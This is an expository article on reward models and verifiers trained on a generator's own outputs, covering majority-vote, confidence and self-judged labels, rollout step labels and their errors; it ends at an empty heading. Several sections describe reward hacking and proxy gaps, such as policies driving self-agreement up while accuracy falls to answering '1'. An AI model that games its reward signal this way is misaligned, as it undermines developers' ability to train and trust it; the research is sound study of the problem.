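# Reward models trained on a generator's own outputs and their bias toward self-consistency

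## What a reward model learns from, and why the source of its labels matters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, the generator. Developers of language models use the scores either to pick the best of several candidate answers or to train the generator toward answers that score well. The reward model learns to score from labelled examples. The labels can come from people, answer keys, test runs or the generator itself, for instance if developers treat its most frequent answer as the right one. A reward model trained on the generator's own labels may learn to favor answers that match the generator's usual output, which is only sometimes correct.

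For open-ended requests the labels are usually comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe: each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the reward model learns to give each response a number, so that the difference between the two numbers predicts which response won. Questions with a right answer allow something more direct. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write the ideal score for a solution $y$ to a question $x$ as

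$$r_*(x,y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x).$$

Every training solution carries a label $z$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \big[z_i \log r(x_i,y_i) + (1-z_i)\log(1-r(x_i,y_i))\big],$$

which grows as the score moves away from the label. Correctness appears nowhere in this loss; only $z$ does. If $z$ records correctness, the score estimates the chance of being correct. If $z$ records something else, the score estimates that.

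A verifier is a reward model, or a language model with a suitable prompt, whose score is meant to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Step scores help when the final answer doesn't show much about where the reasoning went wrong. Step labels take a lot of work to write by hand, so researchers often estimate them from how many continuations of a partial solution reach the known answer.

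### Two uses of a score

In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Selection doesn't change the generator, so a scoring mistake leads to only one bad answer. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 candidates per prompt from a single 8-billion-parameter generator. A reward model's accuracy on their benchmark was a good predictor of its performance in selection, with a correlation of 0.87.

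Reinforcement learning changes the parameters of the generator, now called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. A scoring mistake therefore changes the policy's later outputs, including those on other questions.

A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several samples for the same question. The policy writes a group of solutions, and each solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the advantage of solution $i$ is

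$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Training makes samples that score above their group's mean more probable and those below it less probable, so only relative scores matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that a group whose samples all have the same score contributes nothing to the update, even when all of them are wrong.

Most recipes also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a frozen reference model, typically the policy before training, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the known form of the optimum, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.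 If an answer starts with probability 0.5 and is the only one to earn a reward of 1, the optimum gives it a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not affect whether it moves toward correct answers. Some developers drop the penalty to allow more exploration, as in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025).

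### The generator's outputs and the generator's labels

One meaning of "trained on the generator's own outputs" is that the training samples come from the generator and their labels come from elsewhere. This is good practice, because the reward model has to score what this particular generator writes, including its typical patterns and mistakes.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested how much it helps to train a reward model on the policy's own solutions. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They drew 16 solutions per problem from it, had the much larger GPT-OSS-120B mark each one correct or incorrect, and trained a 32-billion-parameter reward model on a balanced set of about 18,800 marked solutions. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the policy's average on five mathematics contests from 35.2 to 43.4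 percent. When they trained the reward model on other models' solutions with the same recipe, the policy reached 41.1 percent using solutions from a weaker Llama model and 40.4 percent using solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The policy reached 41.9 percent when the same 32-billion-parameter model was prompted to act as the reward model without any reward training, so training on other models' solutions was, if anything, slightly worse than no training.

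Two other results support this. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found that performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on a different mix of prompts. Several of those reward models had top benchmark scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models with high accuracy on other models' outputs but low accuracy on the policy's own train the policy poorly.

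In all of this, the verdict on each solution comes from outside the generator. A gold label is a correctness label from an outside source such as a reference answer, a test run or a proof checker. GPT-OSS-120B is also an outside source, though a fallible one. The verdict can also come from the generator itself. He and colleagues call rewards that come solely from the model intrinsic, and sort them into two families. Ensemble-based rewards use agreement among several samples. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 to every sample that ends in the majority answer and 0 to the rest. Certainty-based rewards use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, on the assumption that a confident solution is more often correct. A generator can also be prompted to grade its own work. Labels from any of these methods are self-made labels. Unlike with gold labels, whatever makes the generator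 produce a wrong answer can also make it score that answer highly.

### Why developers do without gold labels

Cost is the usual reason. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic scoring still requires human work. A program can compare a million answers with a key, but somebody has to write the key, and every new task needs a new answer or set of tests. Writing these is expensive in expert fields.

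Having the answer key may not be enough to label answers correctly either. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a rule-based answer checker, math-verify, disagreed with the language model o3 about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94 percent of them. Because the sample included only disagreements, this figure doesn't measure the checker's general reliability. The choice of checker did affect training on problems with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. With math-verify as the judge, a small model's average score across their benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 16.3 percent, and with GPT-OSS-120B it rose to 31.8 percent. The choice made little difference on problems with mostly numerical answers.

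The deeper reason is that nobody can check the answers to some tasks. He et al. argue that reliable labels become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Creative writing and advice may have several good responses and no fixed answer to compare them with. Proof checkers and test suites can confirm work that no person has the time or skill to review, but they cover only what someone can state formally or execute. For other tasks, the generator's agreement with itself is easy to obtain and always available.

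### Agreement across samples, coherence within one

Researchers relied on agreement among a model's answers before they used it in training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a language model write 40 separate solutions to each question and took the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 percent (one solution, always taking the most probable next word) to 74.4 percent. The method, which they called self-consistency, rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. It also needs answers that can be tallied, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

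The same results show the limits of the hypothesis. At 74.4 percent accuracy, the majority answer was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions. For UL2-20B, the weakest model tested, voting raised accuracy from 4.1 to 7.3 percent, so the majority was wrong more than nine times in ten. Voting is still worth using to answer questions when it beats a single sample, but if the majority answers are used as training labels, the questions it gets wrong are labeled incorrectly.

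Self-consistency, then, is agreement among separate samples for one question. The literature also uses "consistency" for something else, namely how well the parts of a single solution fit together. Internal coherence is a better name for that. It is what Xu and colleagues studied when they deleted or scrambled parts of what a reward model reads. In one experiment a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model wrote 16 solutions per question and a small process reward model chose among them:

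| What the reward model read | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 |
| Question and solution without its first half | 65.5 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 |
| Question and solution without its second half | 64.6 |

Deleting the question did less harm than any other change, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence. That slightly overstates the results. Most of the benefit of selection remains without the question, but not all of it. Selection added only 2.1 points, and deleting the question removed 0.4 of them, about a fifth. With a weaker generator (a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, best of 8, and an outcome reward model), selection added 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of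 them. Supplying the wrong question lowered accuracy to 24.0 percent, below the 24.8 percent without selection.

Coherence within a solution and agreement with the generator's other answers are separate properties. A generator may produce a coherent derivation of an answer it never gives again, or reach the same answer repeatedly through sloppy and incompatible arguments. Training on gold labels can presumably also produce a preference for coherent solutions, because well-formed solutions are more often right. Labels made from the generator's own outputs add a preference for its most frequent answer.

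### Questions A and B

Two invented questions illustrate this. On question A, the generator gives the wrong answer 12 with probability 0.6, the correct answer 15 with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. On question B, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.7. With enough samples for the vote to be stable, the labels are as follows.

| Question | Final answer | Probability | Gold label | Majority-vote label |
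|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 15 (correct) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| A | something else (wrong) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | correct answer | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| B | something else (wrong) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns agree for every sample on question B. On question A, the vote mislabels nine of the ten samples, and the tenth gets the right label only because it matches neither the majority answer nor the correct one. Question A is a wrong-majority question, and 12 is a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that the generator gives again when resampled.

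The vote fails on question A because the generator's errors concentrate on 12, not because its accuracy is low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can recover a correct answer that appears in only 30 percent of samples, provided the wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70 percent of answers to question A were spread thinly over many numbers, 15 would win. Drawing more samples makes 12 more likely to win, and with 40 samples it already wins more than 95 percent of the time.

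In best-of-16 selection on question A, a reward model that had learned the gold column perfectly would return 15 whenever at least one of the 16 samples contained it, which happens 99.7 percent of the time. One that had learned the vote column perfectly would almost always return 12, which is worse than picking a sample at random. In reinforcement learning, for a GRPO group of ten samples in exactly the proportions of the table, gold labels give samples that answer 15 an advantage of +1.53 each and those that answer 12 an advantage of −0.65. With vote labels, the advantages are −1.22 for 15 and +0.82 for 12. The update from vote labels then makes 12 more frequent, which makes the next vote on the same question more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop for wrong majorities in general.

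The underlying principle is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the law to reward models and calls the difference between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted the proxy gap. Self-made labels create this gap in two ways. On question A, the reward ranks the answers wrongly before any training. Across many questions, agreement may be a fair guide to correctness at the start, but training then raises agreement directly, which it can do without making any more answers correct.

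The damage depends partly on how many questions are like A. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so they are most common where gold labels are hardest to get. But according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), training on majority-vote rewards often recovers most of the gain from gold rewards, so the number of wrong labels poorly predicts how much harm they do.

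## Labelling outputs when the correct answer is known

The safest procedure starts from questions with known answers. Developers sample several solutions to each question from the generator, label each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference, and train the reward model on the labelled solutions. In the notation of *V-STaR* (2024), each training example is a triple $(x_i, \hat{y}_{i,j}, z_{i,j})$ of a question, the generator's $j$-th solution to it, and that solution's correctness label. A wrong answer, such as 12 on question A, is labelled 0 however often the generator repeats it.

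Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this method on GSM8K. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model for only two passes over the 7,500 training problems, because its solutions became too similar after that. They then drew 100 solutions per problem, labelled them by final answer alone, and trained a separate verifier on them for a single pass. At test time the verifier picked one of 100 new solutions, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, which they attributed to it memorising the correct answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

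With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until the verifier had 400 solutions to choose from, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. So there is a proxy gap even with gold labels, because the reward model learns them imperfectly and picking the highest-scoring solution favours those it overrates. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues in its generator's solutions rather than thorough checks.

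### Right answers from wrong reasoning

These labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues knew about such false positives, which are rare on grade-school problems but much more common on harder ones. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,400 test cases, annotators marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Among solutions with a correct final answer, which would all get positive labels, they found an error in 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH (competition problems), 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH.

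*FAPO* (2025) reports a similar range across several language models, with 20 to 40 percent of correct-answer solutions being flawed. The share was highest early in reinforcement learning and then fell. Its explanation is that flawed solutions at first help the policy reach answers it can't yet derive properly, but later hold it back because they earn the same reward as sound ones. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed solutions of one small model into six types. In the most striking type, the solution jumps to a crucial result or the final answer with no derivation that the annotators could follow.

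Test suites for code have the same weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that in one training run, 8.82 percent of the programs rewarded for passing the test suite failed a stricter one. About 48 percent of those (interval 36 to 61 percent) were actually wrong, or roughly 4 percent of all rewarded programs. The others failed for reasons such as defective tests in the stricter suite, inputs that the task did not allow, or timeouts.

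False positives, where flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer, do little damage if users only want the final answer, and outcome reward models trained on labels that include them do work. They matter more if somebody will rely on the reasoning. If the generator often takes a shortcut that often gives the right answer, the shortcut will receive mostly positive labels, and the reward model will learn to favor it.

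### Labels for single steps

Scoring each step separately should catch flawed reasoning, but it requires a label for each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, get these labels from the reference answer without human annotators. The method goes by the name of Monte Carlo estimation, and its sampled continuations are called rollouts:

1. Take a solution with steps $s_1,\dots,s_T$ to a question $x$ with reference answer $a^*$.
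2. Cut it after step $t$, keeping the question and everything up to and including $s_t$.
3. Have a language model, the completer, finish the solution $K$ times.
4. Count the completions that end in $a^*$. Call this number $k_t$.

The count becomes a label in one of two ways. The soft label is the success rate, and the hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k_t}{K}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k_t \geq 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k_t = 0.\end{cases}$$

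With $K=8$, a ten-step solution takes up to 80 completions. This requires a lot of computation but costs far less than human annotation, and Wang, Li and colleagues used it to build a training set of about 440,000 solutions. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, selecting from 256 DeepSeek-67B candidates with their reward model gave 47.0 percent accuracy, compared with 45.4 percent for majority voting and 45.3 percent for an outcome reward model.

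### What the count measures

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the completer reaches $a^*$ from the first $t$ steps. The soft label is a noisy estimate of $q_t$, and the hard label equals 1 with probability

$$1-(1-q_t)^K.$$

Neither expression includes the correctness of step $t$, which affects the label only through $q_t$. This quantity also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is and how good the completer is.

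Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so difficult that the completer reaches the right answer from there only 5 percent of the time. With $K=8$, the hard rule labels this step wrong 66 percent of the time, since $0.95^8 = 0.66$. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the completer corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer 30 percent of the time. The hard rule labels this step right 94 percent of the time, since $1-0.7^8 = 0.94$.

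| Step | Success per completion | Labelled right, $K=8$ | Labelled right, $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on a hard problem | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| Wrong, but often repaired | 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With more completions, the correct step is more likely to be labelled correct, but the wrong step will almost certainly be labelled correct too. Requiring more than one success doesn't help, because the wrong step will pass any such threshold more often than the correct one. Soft labels also favour the wrong step, averaging 0.30 for it and 0.05 for the correct one.

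Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that the hard labels were 86 percent accurate with four completions per step. Accuracy fell with more completions, which they attribute to false positives.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a reward model trained on rollout labels scoring a wrong step too high and a correct step too low. The model gives 88.9 out of 100 to a step in one solution that treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), and 40.3 to a step in another that correctly converts a base-3 number to 23.

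*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares rollout labels with the human annotations in *ProcessBench* to see where the labels are wrong. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solves. With a strong Qwen completer, labels that placed the first error too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solves, presumably because it can repair mistakes on them.

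If the generator also completes the rollouts, as in *SCAN*, the labels depend partly on its own abilities. The reference answer comes from outside, but a step gets a good label when this particular generator can reach that answer from there. This is a milder problem than with majority-vote labels, because rollouts that agree on a wrong final answer still don't produce a positive label.

### What reward models learn from rollout labels

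In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared process reward models trained on rollout labels with models trained on other step labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once by prompting a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge each step. They also trained on PRM800K, a smaller public dataset with human step labels. They tested the reward models on best-of-8 selection and on *ProcessBench*, where a model must find the first wrong step or accept the solution as fully correct. *ProcessBench* is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

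| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite order. The differences in finding errors are large, while those in selection are small and may not mean much, particularly as simple majority voting beat all three with 66.2 percent. Wang, Li and colleagues had reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K on MATH, but they had tested only selection.

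Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-N giving full credit for a right final answer even when the reasoning is wrong. A reward model therefore loses no credit for accepting such solutions and may be penalised for rejecting them. A model trained on the original Math-Shepherd data caught only 3.8 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers in *ProcessBench*, while the one trained on human labels caught 38.2 percent. Several public process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Since the lowest score largely decides the ranking, these models were in effect ranking solutions by their final answers.

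The results on Omni-MATH show both errors from the worked example. The reward model trained on rollouts located the error in 12 percent of flawed solutions and accepted 54 percent of correct ones, compared with 30 and 86 percent for the model trained on human labels. On GSM8K, where the completer can usually finish the solution, the rollout-trained model was the best of the three.

### Repairing the labels

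One fix is to add evidence that doesn't depend on finishing the problem. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language-model judge put the first error in the same place. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, but the resulting reward model was still clearly better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels. Hard labels beat soft ones by a wide margin after this filtering, though not before. Raising the number of successes needed for a positive label made results worse. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting at selection by 1.4 points.

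*SCAN* uses no judge. Ding and colleagues measure how often the completer solves each question from scratch and keep the questions on which this solve rate, $p$, is high. They accept solutions that reach the reference answer as correct throughout and run rollouts only on the others. For the steps shortly before the first one with no successful completions, they replace the success rate with

$$\min\left(\frac{k_t/K}{p},\,1\right).$$

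If the completer solves a question 60 percent of the time from scratch and 30 percent of the time from a given step, the step gets 0.5. If it still succeeds 60 percent of the time from that step, the step gets 1. Dividing by the success rate from scratch is meant to make weak and strong completers produce similar labels. But a correct step still gets 0 if all eight completions from it fail, and avoiding that error requires leaving out the hard questions.

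On *ProcessBench* solutions, this cut the share of noisy labels from 56.2 to 19.1 percent with a Llama completer and from 51.8 to 29.4 percent with a Qwen one. The best *SCAN* reward model reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels. It did better than that model on GSM8K and MATH, but worse on OlympiadBench (45.9 against 50.7) and about the same on Omni-MATH, as one might expect from training on questions the completer can already solve. Because *SCAN* accepts every step of a solution that reaches the right answer, it can't catch flawed reasoning in those solutions, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

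To handle repaired mistakes, Xie and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter judge to check whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects step $t$. If so, that completion counts as a failure for step $t$. On the 481 example, this lowered the score from 88.9 to 42.6. Average F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3. They then train in rounds, replacing a label with the reward model's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. After three rounds, F1 was 57.4.

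That second stage assumes that a large disagreement usually means a bad label rather than a bad reward model, and the results suggest this was mostly true here. The stage would miss consistent errors in the labels, because the reward model would learn them and there would be no disagreement. In best-of-8 selection, the final reward model scored 75.9 percent, up from 71.5 with plain rollout labels but barely above the 75.8 from majority voting. Xie and colleagues did not test the reward model in reinforcement learning.

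Rollout labels also contain sampling noise. With 16 completions and a true success rate of one half, the soft label has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a Beta distribution over $q_t$ instead of treating the label as exact. The distribution's mean $\mu_t$ is the score, and its concentration $\kappa_t$ expresses how certain the score is. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of successes, $k_t$ out of 16. When selecting among solutions, they penalise those with many uncertain steps.

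On four multimodal mathematics benchmarks, this improved best-of-16 selection by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model, but detection of wrong steps stayed about the same. This makes sense because the target is still the completer's chance of success. A perfectly trained model of this kind would give the wrong step in the worked example a score of 0.30 with no uncertainty.

So step labels from humans or judges still seem to matter for finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Its method improved on a supervised baseline, but the Qwen team's filtered model was the best overall on *ProcessBench*, and a reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

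### Training a model to judge its own solutions

A developer with reference answers can also train the generator itself as a verifier. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model wrote solutions, and a program compared them with reference answers. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model, rewarding it only for judging correctly whether its solutions were right. The training batches held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and left out questions on which every sample was wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for solving the problems.

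| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve (%) | Accuracy, trained to judge (%) | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and wrote much shorter solutions. Some individual benchmarks differed widely at 7B, where training to judge was better on MATH500 (74.7 against 70.9 percent) and worse on the 2025 AIME contest (11.7 against 18.1 percent). Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average at both 1.5B and 7B (22.7 and 40.3 percent). These results all come from small models and mathematics problems.

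Training to solve helped judging much less. When the models judged solutions from a different generator, training to solve left the 1.5B model's accuracy at about 46 percent and lowered the 3B model's from 59.8 to 55.2 percent. Training to judge raised their accuracies to 62.3 and 65.7 percent. At 7B, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result.

Chen and colleagues think the shorter solutions come from better error correction. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the 7B models to continue them. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the original model or the one trained to solve. This skill would presumably make it a worse completer for hard rollout labels, since a mistaken step would be labelled positive whenever the model repaired the mistake.

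## Labelling outputs when no answer is known, and what the trained model then estimates

Without a reference answer, developers have to use self-made labels, which come from votes, confidence scores or the generator's own verdicts.

### Votes and confidence scores

For a majority-vote label, the developer samples $m$ solutions to a question $x$ and treats the most common final answer as if it were the reference:

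$$\hat a_m(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1[\text{ans}(y_i)=a], \qquad z(x,y)=\mathbf 1[\text{ans}(y)=\hat a_m(x)].$$

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses 16 samples per question. Sampling takes the most compute, though GRPO draws a group of samples anyway. The developer also needs a program that can extract final answers and recognise equivalent ones. This is hard for many tasks outside mathematics, as He and colleagues point out. One workaround they describe is to group solutions by meaning and give each one a reward equal to the share of samples in its group.

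Labelling outputs by vote assumes, as self-consistency does, that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* makes the same assumption but labels pairs of answers and trains the generator to prefer consistent answers over inconsistent ones.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) examined 32 samples per question and found that when few of them agreed, the majority answer was often wrong, even if a correct answer was among the samples. At the lowest levels of agreement, usually none of the samples was correct. Discarding questions with low agreement therefore removes many bad labels, but it wouldn't remove question A, where 60 percent of samples agree on the wrong answer.

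Confidence scores use the probabilities that the generator assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Two of the versions that He and colleagues list are

$$r_{\text{entropy}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big), \qquad r_{\text{prob}}(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The entropy $H$ is low when the generator puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so the first score favours solutions written with little uncertainty about the next token. The second score is the probability of the whole solution, so it depends heavily on length. If every token has probability 0.95, a 100-token solution scores about 170 times higher than a 200-token one. Both scores need only one sample and no answer extraction, so they also work on free text.

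### More samples stabilise the vote without correcting it

A vote label can be wrong because the generator's most probable answer is wrong, or because the samples happened to favour a less probable one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples. For a given question, let

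- $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct,
- $B$ be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong ($\rho<1/2$) and 0 if it is right,
- $V$ be the probability that the vote elects the less probable answer,
- $U$ be the probability that the vote label is wrong.

If $B=0$, the label is wrong only when chance overturns the correct majority, so $U=V$. If $B=1$, the label is wrong unless chance overturns the wrong majority, so $U=1-V$. One formula covers both cases:

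$$U = B + (1-2B)V.$$

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big).$$

Suppose 30 percent of samples are correct. Then $(\rho-\frac12)^2=0.04$ and $V\le e^{-0.08m}$. With 33 samples, $V$ is at most 0.071, so the vote elects the wrong answer at least 92.9 percent of the time. The bound is loose, and the exact binomial probabilities are higher:

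| Samples in the vote | Wrong label if 30% of samples are correct: lower bound | Same case: exact | Wrong label if 70% of samples are correct: exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 33 | 92.9% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 65 | 99.4% | 99.96% | 0.04% |

Extra samples make labels more accurate on questions the generator usually gets right and less accurate, by the same amount, on questions it usually gets wrong. As samples are added, the share of wrong labels in the dataset approaches the share of questions where the generator's most common answer is wrong. With more than two possible answers, the formula is no longer exact, because chance can replace one wrong answer with another.

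Strong agreement also isn't enough to determine whether $B$ is 0 or 1. If 90 percent of samples agree, another vote would almost certainly produce the same answer, right or wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally can't identify wrong majorities without outside labels. Their training method, which makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, addresses only the sampling variation.

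They show the effect of wrong majority votes by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on its own votes for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME contest. The vote labels were almost all wrong throughout training, yet agreement among the samples rose until it approached one, while accuracy fell to zero. All four training methods they compared, including their own, collapsed with this model and contest. The rise in agreement is more informative than the fall in accuracy, because the untrained model scored only 0.8 percent.

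*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse from a much better start. During majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, which is correct for about 2.4 percent of them. Independent random errors in the labels wouldn't all favour the same answer. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, whether vote rewards can replace gold ones depends on such a shared component in the errors. The run also suggests that $B$ can change during training, since many of these questions presumably had a correct majority at first.

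### The generator's verdict on its own answers

A developer can also prompt the generator to judge each of its solutions. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. The simplest is to ask the model whether a solution is correct and use the probability of the word "Correct" as the score. In others, the model reasons first and then gives a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or compares solutions in pairs until one remains. A verdict with reasoning requires one more generation per solution. All of these methods are based on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

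Song and colleagues measure whether this holds with the generation-verification gap. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, which may be the same model,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the generator's average accuracy, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is its output after weighting by the verifier's scores, for example by keeping only accepted solutions. In their example, three of five solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts two correct ones and one wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60 to 66.7 percent, a gap of 6.7 points. For a yes-or-no verdict $v$ and correctness $c$ on a single question, the gap equals $\text{Cov}(v,c)/\mathbb E[v]$. Selection therefore improves accuracy exactly when the verifier accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

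On question A, a rule that accepts whatever matches the majority answer keeps only wrong solutions, so its gap is −30 points. Even with a positive gap, a wrong answer can remain the most common one. Suppose the generator accepts 80 percent of its correct solutions and 50 percent of its wrong ones. About 41 percent of accepted solutions are then correct, up from 30, so the gap is about 11 points. But the wrong answer 12 is still the most common among them, and 15 would overtake it only if the generator accepted 15 at more than twice the rate of 12.

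Song and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per question from models without post-training and collected one verdict on each. For the smallest models, the gap on mathematics problems was zero or negative with nearly every method, even though the models solved some of the problems. On trivia from the Natural Questions dataset, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41.5 percent correctly, but its gap was below one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can't check a fact it never learned. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the same model had an accuracy of only 8.8 percent but a gap of 17.0 points, while smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap.

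*The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies the result on trivia. In experiments with invented facts, it finds a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the training data.

The gap also shrank when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on solutions the models had accepted, falling almost to zero on GSM8K within two or three rounds. The chance of finding a correct solution among many samples fell too, and they think this may be because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. *CoVerRL* (2026) takes the majority answer as a provisional label, then discards the question if the model rejects most of the solutions that reach that answer.

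### Step labels without reference answers

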